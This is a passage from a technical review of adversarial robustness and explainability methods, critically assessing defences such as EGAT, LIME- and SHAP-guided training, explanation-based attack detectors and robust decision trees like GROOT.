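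With ResNet-18, L∞ adversarial training gave higher clean accuracy than the diffusion targets and much higher robust accuracy against L∞ attacks. Gradient training did better with the transformer and with a set of only 5,000 larger training photographs. On those photographs, it reached 74.8 percent clean accuracy and 43.5 percent robust accuracy at 4/255, compared with 54.9 and 28.3 percent for L∞ adversarial training. However, adversarial training could also have used a diffusion model to generate artificial images and make up for the shortage of data.

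The method also takes considerable computation. It requires training a diffusion model first, and each training step then needs an input gradient for every class, which means ten gradients on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, Ganz and colleagues reduced the computation by using ten randomly chosen classes at each step.

The gradient targets may be most useful as an addition to adversarial training. When Ganz and colleagues added them to TRADES, clean accuracy rose from 83.0 to 84.6 percent and robust accuracy at 8/255 rose from 43.5 to 45.8 percent. Adding them to L2 adversarial training raised robust accuracy against L2 attacks by 0.9 points but lowered clean accuracy by 1.3 points.

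Ganz and colleagues also found that a stronger gradient term produced more recognisable gradients and higher robust accuracy. This supports their claim that training for such gradients makes a network more robust. However, the network that Aggarwal and colleagues trained with their smallest budget showed that a network can have recognisable gradients without being robust.

### Masking what a network shouldn't use

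Developers can also use an explanation to find misleading parts of an image, such as a background that often appears with one class, and remove them from the training data. Wang, Uddin and colleagues (2025), in *Explainability-Driven Defense*, did this with Grad-CAM heatmaps. They assumed that a strong network, ResNet-50, looks at the right parts of a picture, and used its heatmaps to alter the training images for a smaller network in three ways:

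- **Binary masks** black out every pixel whose heat is below 80 percent of the image's average.
- **Blurred masks** blur the less important regions and keep the rest sharp.
- **Difference masks** darken the regions that mattered to the small network but not to ResNet-50.

They retrained the small network on each set of masked images, without adversarial training, and then attacked it with PGD and the single-step fast gradient sign method (FGSM).

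Blurred masks appeared to give the best protection against PGD, but the results are no evidence that the network could still recognise anything in the attacked images. On CIFAR-10, accuracy rose from zero to about 10 percent at budgets from 0.02 to 0.10, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. A network that gave the same answer every time would also score 10 percent, because CIFAR-10 has ten equally common classes. On CIFAR-100, the masked network scored about 1 percent, the same as guessing. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 also hardly changed as the budget grew fivefold, although a larger budget should make an attack more harmful.

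With difference masks, accuracy under PGD was zero at every CIFAR-10 budget of 0.02 or more, as it had been without them. Accuracy under FGSM rose by between 0.1 and 2.1 points. Even the FGSM results are doubtful, because the unmasked network's accuracy increased from 7.1 percent at a budget of 0.04 to 9.6 percent at 0.10. A larger budget allows every change that a smaller one does, so FGSM must have missed more damaging changes available at 0.10.

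Wang, Uddin and colleagues don't report accuracy on ordinary, unmasked images, so any loss of clean accuracy is unknown. They also didn't test an adaptive attack. If a system had to mask each new image before classifying it, an attacker could alter the image to shift the heatmap too, so that the system removed the pixels it needed.

### A training loop guided by LIME

*Explainability-Guided Defense* (Wang, Nayyem and colleagues, 2026) reported much larger gains from a more elaborate method. The method uses LIME, which explains one prediction at a time. LIME makes copies of the image with random parts covered, records how the network's output changes, and fits a linear model to the results. Copies closer to the original count for more in the fit. A part of the image with a large weight in the linear model mattered a lot to the prediction.

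The training loop works like this:

1. Train the network normally.
2. Run LIME on the training images.
3. Flag a feature as spurious if its LIME weight is large but a reference ResNet-50 doesn't support it, if the network's gradient there is too large, or if its LIME weight varies too much when the image changes slightly.
4. Mask the flagged features, and add a penalty on the network's gradient at those features.
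5. Add FGSM adversarial examples to the training data, retrain, and return to step 2 until the results settle.

The loss in the final step is

L_task + α × L_adv + λ × L_reg

where L_task is the loss on the training images, L_adv is the loss on attacked images and L_reg is the gradient penalty on flagged features. Only L_reg and the masks depend on the explanations. L_adv is ordinary one-step adversarial training.

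| Images and attack | Baseline | After the loop |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, FGSM at 0.01 | 54.3% | 72.6% |
| CIFAR-10, FGSM at 0.03 | 22.0% | 50.1% |
| CIFAR-10, PGD at 0.01 | 44.1% | 71.4% |
| CIFAR-100, FGSM at 0.01 | 30.4% | 43.6% |
| CIFAR-100, PGD at 0.01 | 23.1% | 42.0% |

A researcher could measure how much the explanations contributed by setting λ to zero, dropping the masks and keeping L_adv. Wang, Nayyem and colleagues mention ablation studies, which remove parts of a method, but give no figures. Adversarial training could account for the whole gain. In the work on catastrophic overfitting, one-step adversarial training alone gave 74.7 percent robust accuracy at a budget of 2/255, which is slightly below 0.01. The networks and attacks were different, so the comparison is rough.

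The attack may also have been weak. The baseline kept 44 percent accuracy under PGD at a budget of 0.01, while the unmasked network in the Grad-CAM study kept 9 percent at the same budget. The results on CIFAR-10-C, a version of CIFAR-10 with noise, blur and simulated weather, are hard to interpret too. Average accuracy under PGD at 0.01 rose from 50.5 to 84.8 percent, but both figures are higher than those for the uncorrupted images, which should have been easier to classify.

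Wang, Nayyem and colleagues also argue mathematically that reducing the gradient at spurious features should force an attacker to make a larger change. To a first approximation, the smallest change that flips a prediction is the top class's lead divided by the size of the gradient. But they treat the reduced gradients as exactly zero, while training only makes them small. Under an L∞ budget, an attacker can still combine the effects of small gradients across an image's 3,072 pixel values, as with the fifty small weights in the linear example.

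The choice of reference network is another weak point. If ResNet-50 itself relies on fragile patterns, the method will treat those patterns as valid. The loop also takes a lot of computation. If LIME makes 1,000 partly covered copies of each image, explaining the training set once takes as many network runs as 1,000 passes through the data, and the loop repeats this every round.

Wang, Nayyem and colleagues say that clean accuracy fell only minimally, but they don't give the figure. They didn't run an adaptive attack.

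### Spotting an attack from its explanation

A developer can also use explanations to screen a network's inputs without changing the network. An attacked input may look ordinary while the network reaches its answer in an unusual way, and an explanation might reveal this.

Most of these detectors use SHAP, which divides a prediction among the input's features. SHAP measures how much the output changes when a feature is added to those already present, and averages this change over every possible order of adding the features. Suppose a model's alarm score is 0.1 with no information, 0.3 with only feature A, 0.2 with only feature B and 0.8 with both. Feature A adds 0.2 if it comes first and 0.6 if it comes second, so its SHAP value is 0.4. Feature B's SHAP value is 0.3, and the two values add up to the full rise from 0.1 to 0.8.

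The list of SHAP values for one input can serve as a signature. In 2020, Fidel and colleagues proposed training a second classifier to tell the signatures of clean inputs from those of attacked ones. That requires examples of attacks, and a new kind of attack may leave a different signature. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness of IoT Intrusion Detection via SHAP-Based Attribution Fingerprinting* (2025) avoids the need for such examples by training only on clean network traffic. An autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and rebuilds it, learns to reconstruct the SHAP values of clean traffic. If it reconstructs an input's values badly, the system flags that input as an attack.

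In *Detecting adversarial evasion in deep learning intrusion detection systems using explainable AI*, Maseno, Sun and Wang (2026) studied two networks that sort internet traffic into ten classes. Both were about 96 percent accurate on ordinary traffic. An FGSM attack reduced the accuracy of one to 60.9 percent and the other to 51.3 percent, and PGD lowered accuracy further. The researchers then measured what they call explanation drift, which is how far the attack had moved the SHAP values, and counted how many of the most important features had stayed the same.

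A small model trained on these two measures detected attacks better than fixed thresholds did. In a larger test, explanation drift remained informative "though not perfectly separable". Some attacked inputs drifted no more than some clean ones, so a detector based on drift alone must miss some attacks or raise some false alarms. Drift from the original input is also harder to measure on a live network than in an experiment, because the defender sees only the input that arrives and has to compare its explanation with something else, such as a typical explanation for the same class.

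Even a low false-alarm rate can make a detector hard to use. Suppose that 100 of a million connections are adversarial, and that a detector catches 90 percent of them and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest. It will raise about 10,090 alarms, of which only 90 are real. False alarms also reduce the share of ordinary inputs that the system handles correctly, even though the classifier's own accuracy on clean inputs doesn't change. If the classifier is 96 percent accurate and the detector rejects 5 percent of ordinary inputs at random, the system will correctly handle only about 91 percent of them.

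Screening also moves the extra computation from training to everyday use. An exact SHAP calculation for 40 features involves more than a trillion combinations, so software estimates the values from a sample or uses shortcuts. The system still has to do this for every input it screens, and an intrusion detector has to do it fast enough to keep up with the traffic.

The greatest weakness is that FGSM and PGD, in their standard forms, try to fool only the classifier. An adaptive attacker would look for a change to the input that makes the classifier give the wrong answer while keeping the SHAP values close to normal. An early explanation-based detector, which Tao and colleagues proposed in 2018, failed when Nicholas Carlini tested it with an adaptive attack. Carlini and David Wagner had already bypassed ten other detection methods in 2017.

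Network traffic may restrict an attacker more than images do, because an altered connection must still follow the network's rules and carry out the attack. Maseno and colleagues point out that attacks that change a table of traffic measurements may be impossible to reproduce in real traffic. An adaptive attacker would have to meet these conditions while fooling both the classifier and the detector. That should make the attack harder, but only an adaptive test can measure by how much.

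## Training for robust predictions and stable explanations together

Explanations need protection even when nobody uses them to detect attacks. In 2019, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou showed that a change too small to see can drastically alter a network's attribution map without changing its prediction. Pachl, Langer and colleagues describe how this could harm a patient in *A View on Vulnerabilites*. An attacker could alter a CT scan so that the diagnosis stays the same but the map highlights a different region. A radiologist who relies on the map may then take the biopsy from the wrong place.

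Several training methods try to protect both the prediction and the explanation map. Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training (EGAT), published in March 2026, makes the strongest claims: much higher robust accuracy and better explanations, with no general loss of clean accuracy and little extra training time.

### How a map can change when the answer doesn't

The input gradient is a slope, and a curve's slope can change a great deal while its height hardly changes. Suppose a network's score depends on one pixel x, on a scale from 0 to 1, as

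s = x + 0.01 × sin(100x)

Suppose a model's score depends on a pixel's value x as x + 0.01 sin(100x). The sine term never changes the score by more than 0.01, but it makes the slope, 1 + cos(100x), swing between 0 and 2. Raising x from 0 to 8/255 increases the score by only about 0.03, yet the slope falls from 2 to almost zero. A saliency map based on the slope would show the pixel as important before this change and irrelevant after it.

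Dombrowski and colleagues traced the fragility of attribution maps to this kind of curvature in 2019. Bhusal and colleagues worked out its effect for a network with a single neuron, s = H(w · x), where w is the list of weights and H is the neuron's activation function. The gradient is g(x) = H′(w · x) × w, and for any two inputs

‖g(x′) − g(x)‖ ≤ max|H″| × ‖w‖² × ‖x′ − x‖

H″ measures how fast the slope of H changes. For a ReLU neuron, H″ has no finite maximum because the slope jumps from 0 to 1 when the neuron switches on. A tiny change to an input near that point can add or remove its whole gradient.

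Softplus, a smoothed version of ReLU, is log(1 + e^(βz))/β, and its curvature never exceeds β/4. For a single unit with β = 8 and a weight vector of length 3, a change of 0.1 to the input can alter the gradient by at most 2 × 9 × 0.1 = 1.8. With β = 2, the limit is 0.45. Halving the weights also divides the limit by four. The formula doesn't carry over directly to deep networks, but it gives developers who want stable explanation maps a reason to try smoother activation functions and smaller weights.

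### Ways to keep a map steady

A developer can change either the explanation method or the network. SmoothGrad changes the explanation method by averaging the gradient over many noisy copies of the image. In the ripple example, averaging over a whole ripple gives a slope of 1, wherever the pixel started. The map becomes steadier, but the network is unchanged and remains just as vulnerable to ordinary attacks.

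Robust attribution regularization (RAR), which Chen, Wu and colleagues proposed in 2019, changes the network. Noppel (2026), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Adversarial Environments*, gives its training loss as

L(θ, x′, y) + λ × ‖IG(x, x′)‖₁

Here x′ is an attacked version of the image x, and IG(x, x′) uses integrated gradients to divide the change in the loss among the pixels. If one pixel raises the loss by 0.5 and another lowers it by 0.5, the total loss doesn't change, so ordinary adversarial training has nothing to correct. The penalty adds the absolute values of the two changes, which gives 1. In 2020, Boopathy and colleagues also trained networks to reduce the discrepancy between the maps of clean and attacked images.

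Other methods don't search for the worst attack. The Cosine Robust Criterion (CRC) penalises the difference between an image's gradient and the gradient of a randomly altered copy. ATEX, from *Defense Against Explanation Manipulation* (2021), moves the image in directions where the gradient predicts no change in the output, and trains the network to keep its output the same there. *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (2026) deals with geometric changes instead of small pixel changes. It trains a network to use the same part of an object after the image is transformed, so that the map moves with the object.

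Bhusal and colleagues added a small block that blurs the early feature maps of an adversarially trained network, to remove sharp local fluctuations that make the gradient change abruptly. On CIFAR-10 and pictures of clothing, the block changed clean and robust accuracy by less than 1 point. On ImageNette, it lowered clean accuracy by 4.2 points, in addition to the large loss from adversarial training.

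Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, report that the ordinary training algorithm, stochastic gradient descent, can produce steadier maps with negligible extra computing. They argue that training which finds a region where the loss is flat with respect to the parameters also tends to reduce curvature with respect to the input. But the gains often didn't extend to maps made from a transformer's attention weights. Softmax, which makes those weights add up to 1, limits how stable they can be. Replacing it with a different weighting rule restored the gains.

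None of these methods guarantees a stable map. *Robust Explanation Constraints for Neural Networks* (2022) offers a guarantee for gradient-based explanations by computing with ranges instead of single numbers. The method starts with the range of values each pixel can take within the attack budget, then carries these ranges forward and backward through the network. If a pixel's gradient must lie between 0.2 and 0.5, no permitted change can make that pixel look irrelevant. However, the ranges are conservative and can become too wide to be useful as they pass through many layers.

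### Ordinary adversarial training as a defence for maps

In principle, ordinary adversarial training could leave an explanation map unprotected, because it rewards only correct answers and the ripple in the earlier example hardly affects the answer. *On the Effectiveness of Explanation-Aware Adversarial Training* (Hahnemann, Noppel and colleagues, 2026) tests whether maps need a separate defence.

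They took small CIFAR-10 networks with a clean accuracy of at least 91.6 percent and fine-tuned them with three standard methods: PGD adversarial training, TRADES and MART, which gives more weight to images the network is unsure about. They also built an explanation-aware version of each, which trains on attacks against the Grad-CAM map and penalises changes in it. RAR, ATEX and CRC completed the comparison. The attacks had a budget of 8/255 and different goals:

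- change the map and keep the prediction
- change the prediction and keep the map, which hides the attack from anyone checking the explanation
- change both

In one test, the attacker tried to make the map show a square. The researchers used seven people's judgments of sample maps to set a threshold for when a map counted as forged. When the attacker had to keep the prediction unchanged, PGD training, TRADES and MART reduced the success rate to zero, though none of these methods uses attacks on explanations during training. RAR, ATEX, CRC and two of the three explanation-aware versions failed to stop the attack.

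The evaluation was demanding because the researchers tuned the attacks separately for each defended network and ran them for 500 steps. But the comparison may favour the standard methods, which had ten epochs (passes through the training data) of fine-tuning, while the explanation-aware versions had at most about six. The settings for ATEX came from a different network design.

The result also covers only Grad-CAM. A network that gives the same answer under attack probably has fairly steady activity in the late layer that Grad-CAM uses, but plain gradients may be less stable. Bhusal and colleagues found that adversarial training made gradient maps steadier under random image noise but worsened relative output stability, which divides the change in the map by the change in the network's scores. On CIFAR-10 this measure rose from 2.33 to 2.55, where lower is better. Part of that rise may come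 from the measure itself, because adversarial training makes the scores change less, and dividing by a smaller number gives a larger result even if the map is no less steady.

According to Hahnemann and colleagues, existing defences reduce clean accuracy by 5 to 22 points. The explanation-aware versions had higher clean accuracy than the standard ones, often above 80 percent. For a developer who uses Grad-CAM, protecting the maps may therefore reduce clean accuracy no further than adversarial training already does. ATEX lost almost no clean accuracy, according to Noppel, but it protected neither the predictions nor the maps well. The explanation-aware versions also needed about six times as much computing as the standard ones, mostly because an attack on a map needs many more steps than an attack on a prediction. Training took 96 seconds with TRADES and 589 seconds with its explanation-aware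 version.

### Stable maps that are wrong

RAR's penalty compares two maps from the same network, one for the clean image and one for the attacked image. Noppel points out that a network that produced the same map for every image would reduce such a penalty to zero. His explanation-aware versions therefore also penalise any difference from the maps of the original, undefended network.

This rules out the constant map but creates another problem. If adversarial training makes a network stop using fragile patterns, its map should change. A penalty that keeps the new map close to the old one may then preserve an explanation of a computation the network no longer performs.

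A map can also be stable because someone designed it to mislead. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes work by Slack and colleagues, who trained models that discriminated on real data but looked fair when examined with LIME or SHAP. The misleading explanation didn't depend on any change to the input, so a test that looked only for sudden changes in the explanation could miss it.

An explanation can be unstable without being faulty, because a faithful explanation has to change when the network's computation does. *Rethinking Robustness* (2025) argues that the usual tests do not separate the stability of an explanation method from the robustness of the model. It proposes judging an explanation method on inputs that the model treats alike, as shown by similar outputs. This is a fairer test of the method, although two inputs can have the same output for different reasons.

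### How EGAT works

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models*, try to make maps both stable and sensible. A stable map could still point to the background, so EGAT also tells the network where to look. It minimises

L_cls + 0.5 × L_adv + L_egl + L_reg

The terms work as follows, with Φ(x) standing for the Grad-CAM map of image x:

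1. **Classification (L_cls)** is the ordinary loss on unaltered images.
2. **Adversarial training (L_adv)** compares an image with a version attacked by PGD. It penalises differences between the two predictions, as TRADES does, and adds 0.2 times the distance between the two maps.
3. **Guidance (L_egl)** penalises differences between Φ(x) and a guide map that marks where the network should look.
4. **Regularisation (L_reg)** blends two images of the same class. The network should classify the blend correctly, and the blend's map should match a blend of the two original maps. This term also penalises large maps, to keep them concise.

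A person would normally have to draw the guide maps, but EGAT instead converts each photograph to greyscale and treats brightness as importance. Chen and colleagues argue that a greyscale image captures contrast and outlines, which often correspond to objects. This may work for a white dog on a dark floor, but if the photograph shows a black cat in the snow, training rewards the network for highlighting the snow.

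They tested how much the guide matters by training a network on one collection of photographs and measuring its clean accuracy on others. With greyscale guides, accuracy was 39.0 percent on one collection and 46.6 percent on another. Hand-drawn guides raised these figures to 45.4 and 56.8 percent, while adding heavy noise to the greyscale guides lowered them to 37.4 and 41.0 percent. Greyscale guides therefore carry some useful information, but much less than a person can provide.

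The paper also offers a theoretical argument for stable maps. Suppose two pictures show the same object against different backgrounds, and the label depends only on the object. If Δ is the size of the change in the background, then the network's output changes by at most

(sensitivity to the background) × Δ + (κ/2) × Δ²

where κ limits how fast the explanation can change. With a sensitivity of 0.01, a κ of 0.001 and a Δ of 10, the output can change by at most 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.15. A steadier explanation does tighten this limit. But the proof treats the explanation as the input gradient, while EGAT trains on Grad-CAM maps, and a small κ for one doesn't imply a small κ for the other. Chen and colleagues also don't prove that their training makes either quantity smaller than ordinary adversarial training would.

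### What EGAT achieved

The experiments used a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet and eight sets of images, which the paper calls domains. Four are collections of everyday photographs, with about 25,000 images in five classes. The other four each come from a wildlife camera in a different place, with about 11,000 images in ten classes. The main attack was PGD with ten steps and a budget of 0.02, or about 5/255.

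To judge the maps, Chen and colleagues used two measures based on the predicted probability p of the correct class:

comprehensiveness = p(whole image) − p(image without the highlighted part)

sufficiency = p(whole image) − p(highlighted part alone)

Suppose a network gives "dog" a probability of 90 percent. If removing the highlighted part lowers this to 30 percent, comprehensiveness is 60 points. A high value is good because the network evidently relied on that part. If the network gives 80 percent when it sees only the highlighted part, sufficiency is 10 points, the drop from the original 90 percent. A low value is good here because that part was nearly enough for the prediction. Both measures depend on the network's confidence, as the deletion and insertion scores do.

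EGAT's robust accuracy averaged 56.5 percent over the eight domains, compared with 13.1 percent for ordinary training and 23.8 percent for the best of six other methods. Its clean accuracy averaged 85.7 percent, slightly above the 84.8 percent for ordinary training. EGAT's clean accuracy was lower than ordinary training's at three of the wildlife cameras, but by no more than about 1 point.

The results for the maps are less clear. Average comprehensiveness improved from 32.6 with ordinary training to 42.0 with EGAT, but average sufficiency worsened from 25.1 to 34.3. At one wildlife camera, removing the highlighted part lowered the probability by 86 points, while showing only that part lowered it by 51. The network therefore relied on the highlighted part, but also on a good deal of the image outside it.

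Chen and colleagues report 37 percent more adversarial accuracy for 16 percent more training time per epoch, but they don't name the baseline for either figure. The baseline for time is very unlikely to be ordinary training, because ten-step adversarial training usually takes about nine times as much computing, and EGAT computes maps as well. Unless most of each epoch was spent on something else, such as loading images, the comparison must be with a method that was already slow. Developers therefore can't use the 16 percent figure to estimate how much longer training would take if they switched from ordinary training to EGAT.

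### Where the gain comes from

Chen and colleagues removed the guidance term and trained the network again. If guidance makes a network more robust and easier to explain, the full method should do better. The first number in each pair below is without guidance and the second is with it:

| Images | Robust accuracy (higher is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
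|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech101 | 97.3% / 98.2% | 3.4 / 9.7 | 23.7 / 1.4 |
| LabelMe | 55.7% / 55.7% | 26.3 / 19.7 | 8.2 / 13.8 |
| SUN09 | 55.2% / 52.2% | 23.5 / 16.4 | 25.2 / 34.2 |
| VOC2007 | 47.6% / 45.2% | 24.8 / 25.7 | 19.3 / 29.6 |
| Camera 38 | 54.3% / 54.5% | 63.5 / 62.8 | 30.8 / 26.3 |
| Camera 43 | 49.6% / 48.3% | 60.5 / 57.0 | 41.9 / 65.5 |
| Camera 46 | 42.8% / 42.4% | 37.7 / 58.4 | 33.1 / 52.1 |
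| Camera 100 | 62.4% / 55.3% | 59.7 / 86.5 | 43.2 / 51.3 |

Without guidance, robust accuracy was higher in five of the eight domains and equal in one. Comprehensiveness was better in four domains and sufficiency in six. Most of the differences in robust accuracy are small enough that they could be due to chance. Each camera has only about 550 test images on average, so a robust accuracy near 50 percent has a standard error of about 2 points. The 7-point drop at camera 100 is less likely to be due to chance.

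Guidance raised comprehensiveness by more than 20 points at two cameras, and clean accuracy was higher with it in most domains, including by 4.7 points on LabelMe. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that guidance can slightly lower robust accuracy, and they suggest leaving it out when nobody needs explanations. The full table doesn't support their claim that guidance clearly improves explanations. Their text discusses Caltech101 and camera 46, where comprehensiveness rose, but both measures of explanation quality got worse on LabelMe and SUN09.

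Removing L_adv instead took away most of the robustness. On LabelMe, for example, robust accuracy dropped from 55.7 to 11.3 percent. The gain therefore comes mainly from L_adv, but the experiments don't separate the effects of its parts. The version without guidance still penalises changes in the map under attack and includes the blending term. Chen and colleagues didn't test L_adv without its map penalty, and none of the six rival methods is plain PGD training or TRADES. In Hahnemann and colleagues' experiments, plain adversarial training protected Grad-CAM maps better than most methods with a map penalty, so it might account for most of EGAT's gain too.

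Chen and colleagues tested EGAT against PGD, FGSM, a version of FGSM with momentum, and SCA, which uses an image generator to make more natural-looking changes. EGAT usually did best against all of them, although at the larger budgets its accuracy under PGD fell to between 10 and 20 percent on the wildlife images. Another gap is that they didn't use AutoAttack or an adaptive attack. They also didn't attack the maps directly or measure how much the maps changed under attack, and their evidence that EGAT's explanations are stable consists of heatmaps for three pictures of dogs.

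Another test measured clean accuracy on collections that the network hadn't trained on. EGAT had the best average rank, 2.17 among six methods, but the published table probably contains errors. For each of the two closest rivals, it lists the same accuracy, to two decimal places, when the training and test collections are swapped, and it does this for three pairs of collections. Some of these figures are far below those of every other method, so a copying mistake may have worsened the rivals' ranks.

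### Phishing emails and broken bones

Applied systems usually train a robust model first and explain it afterwards. U P (2025) did this in *A Robust and Explainable Transformer-Based Framework for Phishing Email Detection*, using DistilBERT, a small language model, and about 18,650 emails, of which 39 percent were phishing.

An attacker can't add 0.02 to a word, so the training alters emails in two other ways. It shifts the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model by one adversarial step. It also corrupts about 10 percent of the characters in 30 percent of the emails, for example by writing "0" for "o". LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients then show which words contributed to the model's answer. A second language model, Flan-T5-Small, turns LIME's most important words into a plain-language warning. The warning is faithful only if LIME identified the right words and Flan-T5-Small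 described them correctly.

U P reports that the system is more accurate and more robust than a standard DistilBERT classifier. However, the training uses random character changes, whereas a phisher would choose the most damaging ones. The training does not reward better explanations, so any improvement in them would be a side effect of robustness.

In *Secure Diagnostics*, Najafi, Pashanejad and colleagues (2025) tested whether such a side effect occurs in X-rays of broken bones. They took five robust ImageNet networks from RobustBench and one ordinary network, kept the learned features fixed, and trained only a new final layer to separate fractured from healthy bones. A surgeon marked the fractures in 69 images, and the team measured what share of the marked points fell within the top 15 percent of each network's gradient map.

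| | Five robust networks | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 97.6–99.2% | 93.5% |
| Robust accuracy (PGD, 4/255) | 69.4–87.0% | 0% |
| Marked points covered by the map | 40.5–62.7% | 25.8% |

A map that highlighted pixels at random would cover about 15 percent of the points. The more robust networks tended to have better maps, but there were exceptions. The fourth most robust network's maps covered 60.9 percent of the points, while the third's covered only 48.0 percent.

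Here the robust networks were better on all three measures, including clean accuracy. Robust features may transfer better to a new task, but the ordinary network had an older design than some of the others, so adversarial training may not explain the whole difference. The most robust network used MeanSparse, the add-on whose gain on CIFAR-10 disappeared under a stronger attack, and Najafi and colleagues used only ten-step PGD. Their test images also included rotated copies and duplicates, which they removed before the surgeon marked the fractures but apparently not before measuring accuracy. If the training images included copies of the same X-rays, the reported accuracies are too high for all six networks.

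Training only the final layer took little computation. A hospital could do the same with a public robust network, because the network's developers have already done the adversarial training.

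## Models that are interpretable and robust by construction

The X-ray study still relied on gradient maps to suggest what its robust networks had used to make their predictions. A developer could instead start with a model that people can read directly and train it to withstand attacks. The training is necessary because even a simple model, such as a decision tree with one question, can be easy to fool.

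### One threshold is enough

Demirören (2025), in *The Search for Optimal Robust Classification Trees*, gives the example of an insurer whose classification tree accepts a car crash claim only if the driver's blood alcohol level was at most 0.05. Anyone can understand this rule, but lowering a reading from 0.051 to 0.049 reverses the decision. With a threshold of 0.03, drivers just over the legal limit would have to lower their readings much more to be covered. But the insurer would also refuse drivers between 0.03 and 0.05, who were within the law, so the more robust tree is less accurate on unaltered readings.

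*Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (2019) showed that ordinary trees and boosted ensembles are vulnerable to attack, like neural networks. In *Efficient Training of Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples*, Vos and Verwer (2020) measured this vulnerability on 14 datasets, using trees at most four questions deep and an L∞ budget of 0.1. Ordinary trees had an average robust accuracy of 55.9 percent. On breast cancer records they scored 34.1 percent, well below the roughly 63 percent that a model would score by always giving the more common diagnosis.

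### Scoring each split on the worst case

Vos and Verwer's algorithm, GROOT, grows a tree one split at a time like the usual greedy method, but it scores each split as though an attacker had already responded to it. The score is the Gini impurity, which measures how mixed a group is. If a share p of the group belongs to one class, then

impurity = 1 − p² − (1 − p)²

Impurity is 0 for a pure group and 0.5 for an even mixture. The score of a split is the average impurity of its two sides, weighted by size, and lower is better.

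Suppose a filter has to separate 10 spam emails from 10 ordinary ones. Question A separates them perfectly, but 4 emails of each kind are close enough to the threshold for an attacker to move them across. In the worst case, each side ends up with 6 emails of one kind and 4 of the other, and the impurity is 1 − 0.36 − 0.16 = 0.48. Question B puts one email of each kind on the wrong side, but no email is close enough to its threshold to cross.

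| | Ordinary score | Worst-case score | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question A | 0 | 0.48 | 100% | 60% |
| Question B | 0.18 | 0.18 | 90% | 90% |

An ordinary algorithm picks A and GROOT picks B. GROOT then sends each email to the side where the attacker would have put it and repeats the process on each side. A developer can specify that only spammers alter their emails, or that only a certain share of them do. Either restriction shifts the balance back towards accuracy on unaltered emails.

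GROOT's trees had an average robust accuracy of 76.9 percent on the 14 datasets, 21 points higher than that of ordinary trees. Vos and Verwer report that all the methods they compared also had good clean accuracy. The robust accuracies are exact, unlike those measured by attacking a neural network, because a program can check every leaf that an attacker could reach. GROOT was also about 100 times faster than TREANT, an earlier method with similar robust accuracy, because it finds the worst case with a formula instead of a search.

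### Robust trees that are provably optimal

GROOT can still miss good trees because it never revises a split. In *Adversarially Robust Decision Tree Relabeling*, Vos and Verwer (2023) explain that the problem grows with depth because each split also commits the tree to a guess about which cases the attacker moved. They keep the finished tree's splits but choose new predictions for its leaves, which raised the robust accuracy of some GROOT trees by up to 20 percent.

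A more thorough method optimises the whole tree at once. Vos and Verwer (2022), in *Robust Optimal Classification Trees against Adversarial Examples*, count a case as an error if the attacker can move it to a leaf with the wrong answer, and use a general-purpose solver to find the tree with the fewest errors. On eight datasets with three budgets each, their best version averaged 73.5 percent robust accuracy, compared with 72.6 percent for GROOT and 38.8 percent for ordinary trees. GROOT was therefore already close to the best achievable. The solver had 30 minutes per tree, and in longer runs it could prove a tree optimal for most datasets only up to a depth of two. Demirören reports a search up to 100 times faster, also for trees of depth two.

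These scores are less impressive when compared with those of a model that always gives the same answer. Attacks cannot change that model's answer, and the class sizes in the eight datasets imply that it would score about 66 percent on average. On the diabetes records, the robust trees scored 64.9 percent at all three budgets, the same as the constant answer. Vos and Verwer deliberately chose budgets large enough to limit any model, so smaller ones would leave more room for a useful tree.

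### The price in larger ensembles

*On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos, 2025) compared forests and boosted trees on six datasets. For each dataset, it limited how much an attack could change an input, choosing the limit so that an attack would overturn about 10 percent of an ordinary forest's correct answers.

| Dataset | Ordinary forest: clean / robust accuracy | GROOT forest: clean / robust accuracy | Training time in seconds: ordinary / GROOT |
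|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | 97% / 86% | 97% / 86% | 0.08 / 0.40 |
| Malware | 58% / 41% | 59% / 58% | 0.62 / 3.20 |
| Ionosphere (radar signals) | 92% / 83% | 94% / 92% | 0.15 / 0.53 |
| German credit | 73% / 70% | 70% / 69% | 0.04 / 0.57 |
| Card fraud | 77% / 10% | 77% / 76% | 0.32 / 2.51 |
| Adult (income) | 85% / 84% | 85% / 84% | 0.27 / 0.63 |

Average clean accuracy was 80.3 percent for both kinds of forest, so robustness did not reduce accuracy overall on these datasets. GROOT raised average robust accuracy by 15 points, but by only 5 without the fraud data, where the ordinary forest did far worse than expected for the chosen budget. Gerlach and colleagues also warn that a model can look robust by mostly predicting the larger class.

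Training a GROOT forest took between 2 and 14 times as long as training an ordinary one, but still only seconds. Proving how robust the forest was took 10 to 100 times longer than training it. A robust boosting method scored about as well as GROOT but took 2,823 seconds to train on the fraud data. These results show that robust training can be fast for tree ensembles, but none of these ensembles is as readable as a single small tree, so the results don't show that a readable model can do the same.

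### When a small tree can be accurate and robust

On some datasets, no model can reach high robust accuracy. If two cases have different labels and no feature differs by more than twice the attacker's budget, an attacker can turn both into the same input, so no model can classify both correctly under attack. Vos and Verwer use this to compute an upper limit on robust accuracy. If 100 cases contain 12 such pairs with no case in common, robust accuracy can't exceed 88 percent.

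Moshkovitz, Yang and Chaudhuri, in *Connecting Interpretability and Robustness in Decision Trees through Separation* (2021), studied data in which cases with different labels are always more than twice the budget apart. An accurate and robust tree then exists, but it may be far too large to read. Suppose the label depends on whether a person answers "yes" to an even number of 20 questions, with "no" coded as 0 and "yes" as 1. Cases with different labels differ by 1 on at least one question, so they remain distinguishable under a budget of 0.4. But the label can't be predicted at all until all 20 answers are known, so the tree needs 2²⁰ leaves, or more than a million.

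They proved a tighter bound on tree size for data that a weighted sum can separate with room to spare. Let each feature run from −1 to 1, let the label y be −1 or 1, and let the absolute weights add up to 1. The condition is that every case satisfies

y × (w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_dx_d) ≥ γ

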